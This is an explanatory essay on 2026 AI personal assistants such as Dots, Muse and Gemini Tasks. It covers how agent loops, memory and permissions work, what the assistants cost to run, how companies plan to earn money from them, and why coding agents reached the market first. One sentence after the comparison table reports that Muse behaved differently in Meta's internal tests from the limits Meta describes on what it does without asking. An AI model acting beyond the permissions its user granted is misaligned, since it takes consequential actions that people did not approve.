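# AI personal assistants: how commercial incentives decide what is released first, how fast and how safely

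## What is an AI personal assistant, and who sells one?

An AI personal assistant is a consumer product built on a language model. It keeps information about its user and carries out tasks for them. A language model is a program, trained on enormous amounts of writing, that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. The assistants on sale at the end of 2026 can read their user's email, keep a calendar, fill in forms on websites and pay by card. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Apple, SpaceXAI (the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, formerly xAI) and several start-ups offer them.

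These companies choose which abilities to release first and how much to check them beforehand. They are competing for the same customers, and their products have access to private messages and bank cards, so commercial pressure affects both how useful the assistants are and how much harm they can do.

### One errand from start to finish

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. If someone asks how to get money back on a television, it may explain price-matching well and draft an email, but the person must still find the receipt, look up the shop's policy and send the claim. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions, with little or no instruction between steps, so it can do those tasks too.

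The technical difference is that an assistant runs the model in a loop. The model's input contains the task and a list of tools, such as a browser or an email account. The model can output a command, such as one to search an inbox or open a web page, instead of an answer for the user. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next command. The loop stops when the model outputs a final message or when a step needs the user's approval.

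*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's post about its assistant, Dots, includes an example in which a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now on sale for $300 less. Dots notices this, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI gives only that outline, but the product's features make it fairly clear how Dots would carry out the task.

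It begins with a connection the user made earlier. Dots can connect to email and calendars from Google, Microsoft and Apple's iCloud, and to other services through plugins, pieces of software that each let the assistant exchange data with one app. The receipt, with its shop, product and price, enters the model's input through the email connection.

Assistants also have memory. A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations, so the product stores information outside the model and later adds the relevant parts to the model's input. In this example, it might store the purchase, or a remark from last month about wanting to save money. Dots also draws on the user's past conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Users' control over what is stored varies by product. People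 can tell Meta's assistant, Muse, to forget specific things, as Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains. But Dots users cannot delete individual memories and have to delete the whole assistant to clear them, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported in December.

The user may have closed the app days before the price drops, but the assistant keeps working because it runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre with its own browser and files. OpenAI, Meta and Google all use some version of this design, and Shivam (2026) explains why in *Chatbots to always-on AI*: a chatbot needs little more than a model and a conversation, while an agent that works continuously needs somewhere to run software, store files and keep its place between sessions. In the television case, the model uses the machine's browser to read the new price and find the policy.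 According to Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots*, the user can open the machine at any time to see what is happening.

The assistant now needs permission. The user grants some permissions in advance. Muse users, for example, can let it read their mail but not send any. The assistant requests other permissions during the task, just before a step with consequences. Here, the user gets a message about the refund and approves it. Dots can then sign in to the shop's website with a login from the user's password manager, fill in the claim and report back.

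Designers have to decide how often an assistant should interrupt the user, because one that asks about everything saves very little time. OpenAI said in December that it had made Dots less likely to ask for permission that the user had already given, while still checking before "important actions". OpenAI largely decides which actions count as important. A single instruction can also imply several permissions. In Shivam's example, booking a flight may involve logging in to an airline's site, making a payment and accepting legal terms on the traveller's behalf.

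A shop may also refuse to deal with an assistant. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace as an unauthorised agent, regardless of what Muse's owners had agreed to. Some tasks are too hard for the software. Shivam reports that Meta has been testing the use of human contractors to take over phone calls that Muse cannot finish.

### From set commands to OpenClaw

Technology companies have promised AI personal assistants for decades. Siegler's *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* traces the idea from Apple's "Knowledge Navigator" concept video of the 1980s through Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana. He concludes that the technology was never good enough, because it could handle a demonstration or two but failed at nearly everything else.

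Apple's Siri (2011), Amazon's Alexa (2014) and Google Assistant (2016) reached ordinary homes, but they could do little more than set a timer, play a song or read out the weather. The software matched each spoken request to one of a fixed set of commands that engineers had written. A request outside the set usually led to a web search or a reply that the assistant couldn't help.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, removed that limit for conversation, since a language model can respond to almost any request in ordinary words. At first it produced only text. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a feature that let its Claude models operate on-screen interfaces, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s answer to Claude Cowork*. OpenAI followed in 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a browser but, as VentureBeat noted, could not use programs outside it. That July OpenAI merged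 Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four.

Most agents in 2025 did one job at a time, when someone asked, but OpenClaw kept running. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 as open-source software, meaning anyone could read, change and run the code, and it became a craze among enthusiasts in early 2026. They installed it on their own computers and had it manage their inboxes, book restaurant tables and check them in for flights, according to Exame (2026). It was hard to set up and had obvious security problems, so it was never going to reach most people in that form. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger to lead its work on personal agents, while OpenClaw continued under a foundation with OpenAI's support.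 Other companies pursued the same idea, including Meta, which modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*.

### The products of 2026

Most of the large companies released their assistants first to their highest-paying customers, then quickly extended them to cheaper plans. Google announced Gemini Spark in May and opened it that month to US subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, according to Samaa TV's *Gemini Spark AI assistant expands to lower-priced Google plan*. Ultra cost $100 to $200 a month. By late July, US subscribers to the $20 Pro plan had it too, according to Moon (2026) in *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the product, by then called Tasks in Gemini, was free in six countries, which UA.News'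 *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode* lists as the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. Rijo (2026) adds in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that in the United States the assistant can also phone businesses, in all but five states, and pay by card. Two weeks later, Google extended free access to 190 countries and territories, according to La Nación's *Gemini Tasks, el agente de IA de Google, ya está disponible* (2026).

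The minimum price for access to Dots fell faster. When they launched on 29 September, consumers needed a ChatGPT Pro plan, which cost $100 a month or more according to Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*. Nine weeks later, Dots were available on the $20 Plus plan, including in Europe. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents Grok Bot as a team of "AI teammates", and the product leans towards office work. It was first available on plans that cost between $120 and $300 a month, according to Digital Trends' *Grok Bot wants to take work off your plate*. By November, it was available on a $20 plan, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*.

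Meta, by contrast, made Muse free from its first day, Tuesday 8 September, though only in the United States. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) confirms the date. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* that Muse plans meals, suggests exercise and organises the day by itself, but needs the user to confirm a purchase.

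Apple's rebuilt Siri, or Siri AI, has the easiest route to users because it comes installed on Apple's devices. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, still rated it below Muse and Dots in October. He found that Instinct was the start-up people liked best, partly because it does so much unprompted. Some of its early users had already complained about security and trust.

| Assistant and seller | Launch | Who can use it | Price per month | What it may do without asking | Source |
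|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark, now Tasks in Gemini (Google) | May 2026 | Adults with a personal Google account in 190 countries and territories; not the European Economic Area, UK, Switzerland or Nigeria | Free; paid plans raise the limits | Tidy an inbox, manage a calendar, watch prices. Asks before spending money or sending email | La Nación, Shivam |
| Grok Bot (SpaceXAI, with the coding company Cursor) | 11 August 2026, as a beta | Subscribers to certain Grok, Cursor and X plans | From $20 (Cursor) or $30 (Grok) | Work through a job in the user's apps and websites. Can queue consequential steps for approval | Engadget, SpaceXAI |
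| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026 | US residents aged 18 or over, at launch | Free; $20 or $100 for heavier use | Plan, organise, research. Asks before sending email or buying | Meta, Asianet Newsable |
| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 | ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, and Enterprise customers | From $20 | Watch connected accounts and websites, research, draft. Asks before every purchase | OpenAI, Engadget |
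| Siri AI (Apple) | Autumn 2026 | Owners of Apple devices | Comes with the device; daily limits on some features, and perhaps a paid tier later | Read the screen; search messages, mail, photos and the web | Siegler, Exame |
| Instinct (start-up of the same name) | In use by 1 September 2026 | Mainly consumers | Not stated | Make the first move: "super proactive", in Siegler's words | Siegler |

The column on what each assistant may do without asking is based mostly on the sellers' own descriptions. The software can behave differently from what sellers describe, as Meta's employees found when they tested Muse.

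### What it costs to run an assistant

Even paid plans tend to have usage limits, mainly because of inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model each time it is used. A company pays for training before launch, but it pays for inference on every request. So, unlike with most software, a customer who uses the product twice as much costs roughly twice as much to serve.

Developers count this use in tokens, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. The bill for a request is roughly the number of tokens the model reads times the price of reading one, plus the number it writes times the (higher) price of writing one. For a chat answer both numbers are small. An agent goes round its loop many times, and on each round the model has to read the history of the job so far as well as the latest result. If every step adds *k* tokens to the history and the job takes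 *n* steps, the model reads

*k* + 2*k* + 3*k* + … + *nk* = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, about a short web page, and the errand takes 50 steps. The model then reads 2.55 million tokens, against perhaps a couple of thousand for a simple question. An errand with twice as many steps costs about four times as much. Developers can soften this by summarising the history or by reusing earlier computation, but a long errand remains far more expensive than an answer.

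Indulgexpress' *Meta introduces Muse* gives Muse's free allowance as 100 million tokens a week, which would cover about 39 errands of that size if Meta counts every token the model reads. Computer tasks can also take a long time. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of models doing tasks on a computer. The previous model took about 75.

Inference cost also depends heavily on the model. Dots first ran on Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model, and by November could also run on GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). OpenAI charges outside developers one-fifth as much per token for GPT-6.1 Sol, another of its newer models, as for Astra, though its own costs may differ. Cheaper models are probably part of the reason assistants reached the $20 plans, but a company might also start with a few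 high-paying customers to find the faults before millions of people encounter them.

### Who trains the models, and who else is affected

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI and Google are frontier developers that also sell assistants. Instinct and a rival start-up, Town, build on models that other companies train. They can switch to whichever model is best or cheapest, but they depend on suppliers who may also be competitors. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI moved to end Cursor's access to its models, and Siegler raises the same risk for any company that relies on another company's models. Anthropic is a frontier developer, but in October it had no obvious entry in the consumer race. Which companies count as frontier developers can change within weeks. Siegler was impressed that Muse worked so well "without a true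 frontier model powering it", but by the time he published this, Meta had released a stronger model.

Assistants also affect people who never chose to use them. Economists call a harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. According to Meta's launch post, Muse can take account of friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner party invitations, so details that may reveal a friend's health or religion end up in an assistant the friend never signed up for. Grok Bot can research sales prospects and write to them in the user's voice, and the extra pitches take up the recipients' time. Arab News mentions a more serious externality, the risk to people "on the receiving end of agent misbehavior". Shoppers without an assistant can also benefit if assistants that chase refunds push shops towards lower prices.

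Buyers compare assistants on what they get and what they pay, and neither reflects harm to strangers. A company therefore earns very little by preventing that harm, unless a court or regulator would make it pay or its reputation would suffer.

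## Why do companies want this market, and how could it pay?

An assistant that runs errands costs far more to operate than a chatbot, and most people who use one pay nothing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that Muse's running costs would have to fall a lot before it could make a profit. OpenAI as a whole spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. Both companies are still trying to sign up as many people as they can, because an assistant could be worth a great deal to the company that owns it even if few users ever pay.

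### The default position

A product is the default if people use it unless they choose another. An assistant could be the default for shopping, travel and paperwork at once. Someone who tells Muse to find running shoes may never open Google, Amazon or the shoe shop's app, and Meta's software then chooses which shops to check. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, argued that the owner of such an assistant could establish itself in every stage of online business, from search to payment.

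Google's payments to Apple give some idea of what being the default is worth. For years Google has paid to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser. iPhone owners can change the setting in a few taps, but most leave it alone. Google paid $20 billion for 2022, according to court documents from the US government's antitrust case against it. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he cited Google's own estimate that without the deal it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple devices and roughly $28 billion to $33 billion in net revenue. So Google expected most iPhone users to accept a different search engine rather than change a setting.

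Google has begun to buy the same kind of position for its assistant. One of its executives testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on Samsung phones. That September, Judge Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser or Gemini app, but let it keep paying for placement. Meta and OpenAI have no phone operating system of their own, so they need to win users before the assistant that comes with the phone is good enough for most people.

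Companies may be overestimating how much they need to hurry. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses phone-app data on seven chatbots from May 2023 to December 2025. In the month after each of 15 major launches, the total number of daily users rose by about 14% on average. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released one. The data can't show that the launches caused the growth, but they suggest that the companies weren't competing for a fixed number of customers.

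Assistants might be different from chatbots, though. People can easily keep two chatbots on a phone, but few will want two assistants tidying the same inbox. ChatGPT's downloads fell by 25% in the weeks after Muse came out, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. That covers only a few weeks, and downloads can fall for many reasons.

### Memory and switching costs

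An assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user. It can pick a restaurant without asking about allergies again, or book the seat the user always chooses. Early in 2026 Meta said its goal was agents that "understand your goals and then work day and night", according to Radio Generation's *Meta reports 3.5 billion daily users as AI push gathers pace*. This knowledge is also valuable to Meta's older products. When Meta described plans to use AI more heavily in recommendations and advertising on Facebook and Instagram, it said it would be able to develop "a first-principles understanding of what you care about".

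An assistant also becomes harder to leave as it learns about its user. A switching cost is what a user loses in time, data or convenience by moving to a rival product. Someone who switches assistants after a year has to connect their accounts to the new one, grant all the permissions again and put up with its early mistakes.

This hold on users may be weaker than it appears. Their email and calendars are usually held by Google, Microsoft or Apple, so a new assistant can reach them within minutes. Only the old assistant's memory stays behind, and companies that want a rival's customers have a reason to help move it. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google both released tools for importing what another chatbot had stored about a user.

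Zuckerberg hopes to gain a stronger hold on users through a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, though this is still only a plan. In Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, he says this is part of the reason Meta does not charge everyone from the start. He expects Muse to be more useful once many people and businesses are on it. Two friends' assistants might find an evening when both are free, or a shop's assistant might settle a complaint with a customer's. If that became common, a person who left Muse would lose those connections as well as the assistant's memory.

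### Older businesses to protect

Assistants could damage Google's very profitable advertising business. When someone asks ChatGPT for a good restaurant nearby, Google loses a chance to show an advertisement and learns nothing about what that person wanted. Cohen and colleagues describe Google's Gemini app as a loss leader, a product that a company gives away or sells cheaply to support sales of something else.

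Cohen and colleagues estimate that in December 2025 Gemini had a little over 60 million daily users on phones and earned about 60 cents a year from each, or about $36 million a year in total. Google's annual advertising revenue was more than $260 billion, so if Gemini kept even 1% of that from going elsewhere, it would protect about 70 times what it earned directly. App-store data miss much of Gemini's use, since Google also builds it into Search and its office software, but the gap between the two amounts is so large that a better count would hardly change the argument.

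Apple makes most of its money from devices, so Siri AI can pay for itself by keeping people on iPhones. Rivals' assistants run mostly in data centres and work much the same on any phone. If those assistants did most of what people want from a phone, people would have less reason to buy an expensive one.

Meta depends on those phones too. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion of its 2022 revenue. Zuckerberg would like a device that Apple does not control. In 2025 he predicted that glasses would be the main way people use advanced AI, according to Storyboard18's *AI boosts Instagram and Facebook ads, driving conversions and growth*. Meta makes little profit on the glasses, so it hopes Muse will help it sell subscriptions to the people who wear them, as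 Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reported.

Meta also had fewer alternatives than its competitors. NDTV Profit's July 2025 column *Meta Pivots On AI Under The Cover Of A Superb Quarter* pointed out that Meta had no presence in the workplace AI market, where OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were competing. Its AI spending therefore had to pay off in the consumer market.

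### Data centres already under construction

Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, notably on data centres and their chips. In the third quarter it spent $34.9 billion, slightly more than the cash its operations brought in. Meta (2026) told investors in that quarter's results that it could move computing capacity between training models, its core business and new products.

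Much of the cost of a data centre stays the same whether the machines are busy or idle, so once a company has committed to building one, almost any paying use is better than none. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic has promised more than $500 billion to six suppliers over a decade, and many parts of those contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. An assistant with a billion users could keep many machines busy.

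However, Meta currently has no idle machines. Zuckerberg said in October that a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle to offering Muse worldwide. Muse competes for capacity with Meta's other work, including the systems that choose advertisements.

I doubt that spare capacity explains much of Meta's interest so far.

Reassuring investors probably matters more. They had worried for months about how much Meta was spending, and Muse was a product they could connect to that spending. Meta's share price rose about 29% in September, the month of the launch, according to Al Bayan.

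### Four ways to earn money

Subscriptions are the simplest source of revenue and a predictable one, but most people choose not to pay. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A flat monthly fee also attracts the people who plan to use the product most, and they cost the most to serve.

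In December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's main measure of success. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, he wrote that OpenAI would keep the free version of ChatGPT but would sometimes build new capabilities first for people and companies that could pay.

Advertising brings in money from everyone else. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* explains the system, based on OpenAI's own description. While ChatGPT writes an answer, a separate model reads the conversation and turns the person's needs into search queries. The system uses these queries to find matching ads, then enters the suitable ones in an auction. The winning ad appears below the answer with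 a label.

These ads are valuable because of what users reveal in conversation. Suppose someone mentions that they run a small agency, need clients to approve work and don't want to pay for guest accounts. When they later ask what project management software costs, an advertiser that offers free guest accounts can reach a customer who wants them. If the user allows personalised ads, the system can also draw on past conversations. A personal assistant would have far more information to use, because it also reads receipts and calendars.

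By August OpenAI's advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and by October it had spread to 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The $1 billion is about 2% of OpenAI's total revenue. The company is aiming for $2.5 billion from advertising (Digiday, *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*) and projects $100 billion by 2030 (Digiday, *Here’s what OpenAI needs to do to reach its billion-dollar ad ambitions*).

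Advertisers have doubts. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were saying publicly that the ads were not producing results. Others told Digiday that they could not measure whether the ads worked, or that OpenAI had too few ad slots for them to spend the money they had set aside. OpenAI may be able to fix these problems as the business grows.

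Advertising suits an assistant less well than a chatbot, because an assistant can work while its owner is asleep, when nobody is there to see an ad. Users of OpenAI's assistant, Dots, do not yet see ads, because OpenAI shows them only on its Free and Go plans, which do not include Dots.

Taking a cut of each transaction avoids both problems, because the shop pays only when a sale happens and nobody has to watch anything. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases people make through Muse. Shopping is already the most common use of Muse, and Zuckerberg said people spend an average of $200 per purchase, according to Engadget. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports only that just over a quarter of users average more than $200.

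Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per American user than the several hundred dollars a year that Facebook and Instagram earn. Meta has described its cut of purchases only as small. If the cut were 2%, Meta would earn $4 on a $200 purchase, and a user would have to make 75 such purchases a year to bring in $300. At 10%, 15 purchases would be enough, but shops with thin profit margins could hardly afford that. Meta would probably need revenue from subscriptions or advertising as well as its cut to reach his figure.

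Shops also have to agree to pay. Amazon has blocked Muse altogether. OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and planned to take a fee on each sale, but in March 2026 it let shops use their own checkouts instead. A fee on sales also gives the company selling an assistant a reason to want its users to buy things they may not need.

The last source is licensing, in which the maker of a model or an assistant sells it to a device maker. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would provide the basis for the new Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Google's payment to Apple for the default position in Safari was about twenty times larger. The two contracts cover very different things, but one plausible reason for the gap is that several companies can supply Apple with a good model, while only Apple can supply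 access to iPhone owners.

### OpenAI's customers and Anthropic's

OpenAI started with consumers and has been adding businesses. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that businesses provided about 40% of revenue and that she expected their share to approach half by the end of the year. Revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion. If consumers still provided 60% of it, the 100 million paying customers paid an average of $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus. If they provided half, the average was about $17. Both averages are plausible, since some customers pay $8 for the Go plan and others pay $100 or more.

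OpenAI's operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion after certain accounting adjustments. By the end of September, its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had claimed, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Mint reported that this annual rate then stayed roughly flat until the end of November, leaving it about 20% short of OpenAI's internal goal.

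Anthropic instead concentrated early on models that write computer code and sold them mainly to businesses. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because it counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. But this accounting difference cannot explain the gap of more than $10 billion between the two companies' losses.

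Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token. A business that doubles its use of Claude roughly doubles its bill, whereas a person on a $20 plan who doubles their use pays the same amount but costs the seller more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier.

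Businesses also spend far more than individual consumers. More than 11,900 of them had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. One customer of that size is worth at least as much as 416 people on a $20-a-month plan. But Anthropic's top five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, and any of them could cut back or leave.

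Anthropic's success is an argument against rushing into consumer assistants, at least for a company that can sell to businesses instead. OpenAI is trying to sell to both consumers and businesses, and its consumer revenue helps pay for training its most capable models.

### What an average user has to bring in

A simple sum shows how much depends on running costs. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each month, a company's profit or loss on its average user is

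share of users who pay × monthly price + other revenue per user − running cost per user.

Suppose 5% of users pay $20 a month and the company has no other revenue. Its monthly revenue averages $1 per user. If the average user costs $5 a month to serve, the company loses $4 on each one, and signing up more people increases the loss. If the cost falls to $0.50, the company makes a profit of $0.50 on each user, and signing up more people increases the profit.

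| Assumptions | Revenue per user | Running cost per user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% pay $20 | $1.00 | $5.00 | Loses $4.00 |
| 5% pay $20; each errand costs a tenth as much | $1.00 | $0.50 | Earns $0.50 |
| The same, but people run three times as many errands | $1.00 | $1.50 | Loses $0.50 |
| Three times as many errands, and 8.5% pay $20 | $1.70 | $1.50 | Earns $0.20 |

If each user costs $5 to serve, a quarter of all users would have to pay $20 for the company to break even. If each costs $0.50, one in forty would be enough. ChatGPT has had paid subscriptions for years, and fewer than one in ten users pays, so reducing computing costs is a more promising route to profit than persuading more people to pay.

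The third row shows how the plan could fail. When something becomes cheaper to run, people tend to use more of it, and companies tend to spend part of the saving on a better, more expensive model. An assistant that watches prices all day can use almost any amount of computing. The calculation also leaves out training, salaries and marketing, so a company that earns $0.20 per user by this measure could still lose a lot of money overall.

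### Meta's figures for Muse

Zuckerberg's plan for Muse follows the same reasoning. He told investors that Meta expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let it turn a profit "once the revenue lines are at scale", according to KSAT, a Texas television station. Meta has barely begun to build those sources of revenue. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, expects the company's AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027.

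Demand looks strong so far. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, six weeks after the launch. About 25% of them, or some 2.5 million people, used Muse on any given day. Zuckerberg said this was more than twice the starting level of Threads, Meta's text-based social network.

For comparison, about 43% of ChatGPT's monthly users and 17% of Gemini's opened the phone app on a given day in December 2025, according to Cohen and colleagues. The comparison is slightly unfair to Muse, because Meta counted everyone who had ever set up an account, including those who had already stopped using it. But curiosity still raises use of a product only six weeks old. Since Muse is free for most people, these figures don't show how many would pay.

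Financial analysts disagree widely about how much Muse will earn. Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank predicted 2030 revenue of between $2.4 billion and $36 billion, The Daily Upside reported. Citi's analysts predicted $27 billion. Bank of America's analysts expected Muse to use up computing capacity without bringing in revenue through at least 2027. The top of Black's range is fifteen times the bottom, which suggests that nobody has much evidence about how people will behave once Meta starts charging.

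Even the highest forecast for 2030, $36 billion, would be only about a quarter of Meta's capital spending for 2026, and it would be revenue, not profit. Muse does not have to repay all that spending, because the same data centres also improve Meta's advertising, its main source of money. But Meta plans to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. If it had a billion users in 2030, the highest forecast would be $36 per user a year, a small fraction of the several hundred dollars that Zuckerberg expects from each American.

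### Alexa and the case that few people will pay

Amazon has already lost a great deal of money on a bet of this kind. It sold its Echo speakers cheaply and expected people to shop through Alexa, the assistant inside them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. This figure also covers products such as Kindle readers and Fire TV, so Alexa's share is unclear. Business Insider reported in 2022 that the division responsible for Alexa was on course to lose about $10 billion that year.

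People had hundreds of millions of Alexa devices in their homes but mostly used them for a few simple commands, none of which earned Amazon much. Managers defended the losses internally by crediting each device with money its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon. Google makes a similar argument for Gemini, that a free product protects revenue in another part of the company. This is just as hard to check from outside, and companies can use such arguments to justify losses for a long time.

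People already shop with Muse, which gives it a clear advantage over Alexa. Muse can compare products, read reviews and fill in a form, while Alexa users had to buy things by voice without seeing them. But Muse can also cost more to run. Setting a timer on an Echo costs Amazon almost nothing, whereas a fifty-step errand on Muse can take millions of tokens. If people enjoy Muse but never pay for it, Meta's losses will grow faster with use than Amazon's did.

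Those who doubt that people will pay can also point to ChatGPT, the best-known AI product in the world. It has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 90% of them do not pay. An assistant that saves someone an hour a week may well be worth $20 a month to them, but many people do not have an hour of errands that they would trust to software. Optimists reply that 100 million paying customers is already an enormous business, and that an assistant could visibly earn back its fee by getting refunds and finding lower prices.

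Even if people value assistants, competition may keep the price close to zero. OpenAI cut the price of Dots sharply within weeks of the launch. Google now gives its own assistant away in most countries, and can afford to because its advertising business covers the cost. OpenAI has no such business, so it has to persuade people to pay for something Google offers for free.

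## Which capabilities reach the market first, and why?

Programmers and their employers were paying for AI agents long before Meta or OpenAI sold one for household errands. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software, as a research preview in February 2025. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion by that November and $2.5 billion by the following February, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Meta launched Muse nineteen months after Claude Code and has earned little from it so far.

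An agent that edits a company's software doesn't sound easier to build than one that books a table. But AI companies could expect to earn far more from it. A rough formula for the monthly profit per user from a capability is

uses per month × (revenue per use − inference cost per use − seller's share of expected harm per use).

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The seller's share of that harm is whatever the seller loses through refunds, lawsuits, fines or departing customers. Revenue per use depends on what a success is worth to the buyer, how easily the buyer can check the work, and how much the buyer loses from a mistake.

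Some of the most familiar uses for an assistant are at a disadvantage because people need them infrequently. Google co-founder Larry Page had a "toothbrush test", which a product passed if people would use it once or twice a day. Siegler points out that booking travel, which companies have used for years to demonstrate assistants, fails this test because most people take only a few trips a year. A programmer, by contrast, may give a coding agent dozens of jobs in a day.

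Employers also pay more readily than households. Anthropic's Max subscription costs $100 to $200 a month. If a programmer costs an employer $100 an hour, the $200 version pays for itself once it saves two hours of work a month.

Price and frequency can't fully explain the order of release. Office workers handle email all day and their time is expensive too, yet email agents came later.

### Why coding agents came first

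A computer can check much of the work in programming. Programmers write tests, small programs that run the software and compare its result with the correct one. For example, if a billing program should charge on the last day of each month, a test can give it the date 31 January and check that the next bill falls on the last day of February.

AI companies use such tests in a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, the tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, and training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely. If marking one attempt automatically costs a tenth of a cent, marking a million costs $1,000. Paying people $1 per plan to judge a million dinner-party plans would cost $1 million, and the judges would disagree about what makes a good party.

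Tests also help after release, because they let customers use an agent that often fails. As an invented example, suppose a successful task is worth $20 to the user and a failed one is worth nothing. A programmer can catch the failures by running tests, which takes 50 cents' worth of time. A traveller has to check the dates, names and fare rules of a booking, which takes $10 worth of time, and a missed mistake costs $300. At the same failure rate, an agent can therefore be worth using for the programmer but not for the traveller.

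| How often the agent succeeds | Value per coding task, with tests | Value per booking, if the user checks | Value per booking, if the user doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $13.50 | $4.00 | −$76.00 |
| 90% | $17.50 | $8.00 | −$12.00 |
| 98% | $19.10 | $9.60 | $13.60 |

At a 70% success rate, for example, the coding agent is worth 0.7 × $20 − $0.50 = $13.50. The travel agent isn't worth as much until it succeeds about 98% of the time, which is also when the traveller can stop checking its work. So a company with a fairly unreliable agent can sell it to programmers years before it can sell it to travellers.

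Tests miss some faults, including security holes that nobody thought to test for. But programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change in seconds, whereas an email to a landlord can't be taken back once it is sent.

Errors do the most damage in long errands. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, described AI systems as excellent at generating code but still poor at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. A failing test helps a coding agent by showing that something has gone wrong and often roughly where. An assistant that has misread a shop's returns policy may get no such signal until the refund fails to arrive.

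Another reason coding came first is that the people who build AI models are programmers, so they notice when a coding agent fails and know what a good one would do. They also use coding agents to speed up their research, so the agents would be worth developing even without customers.

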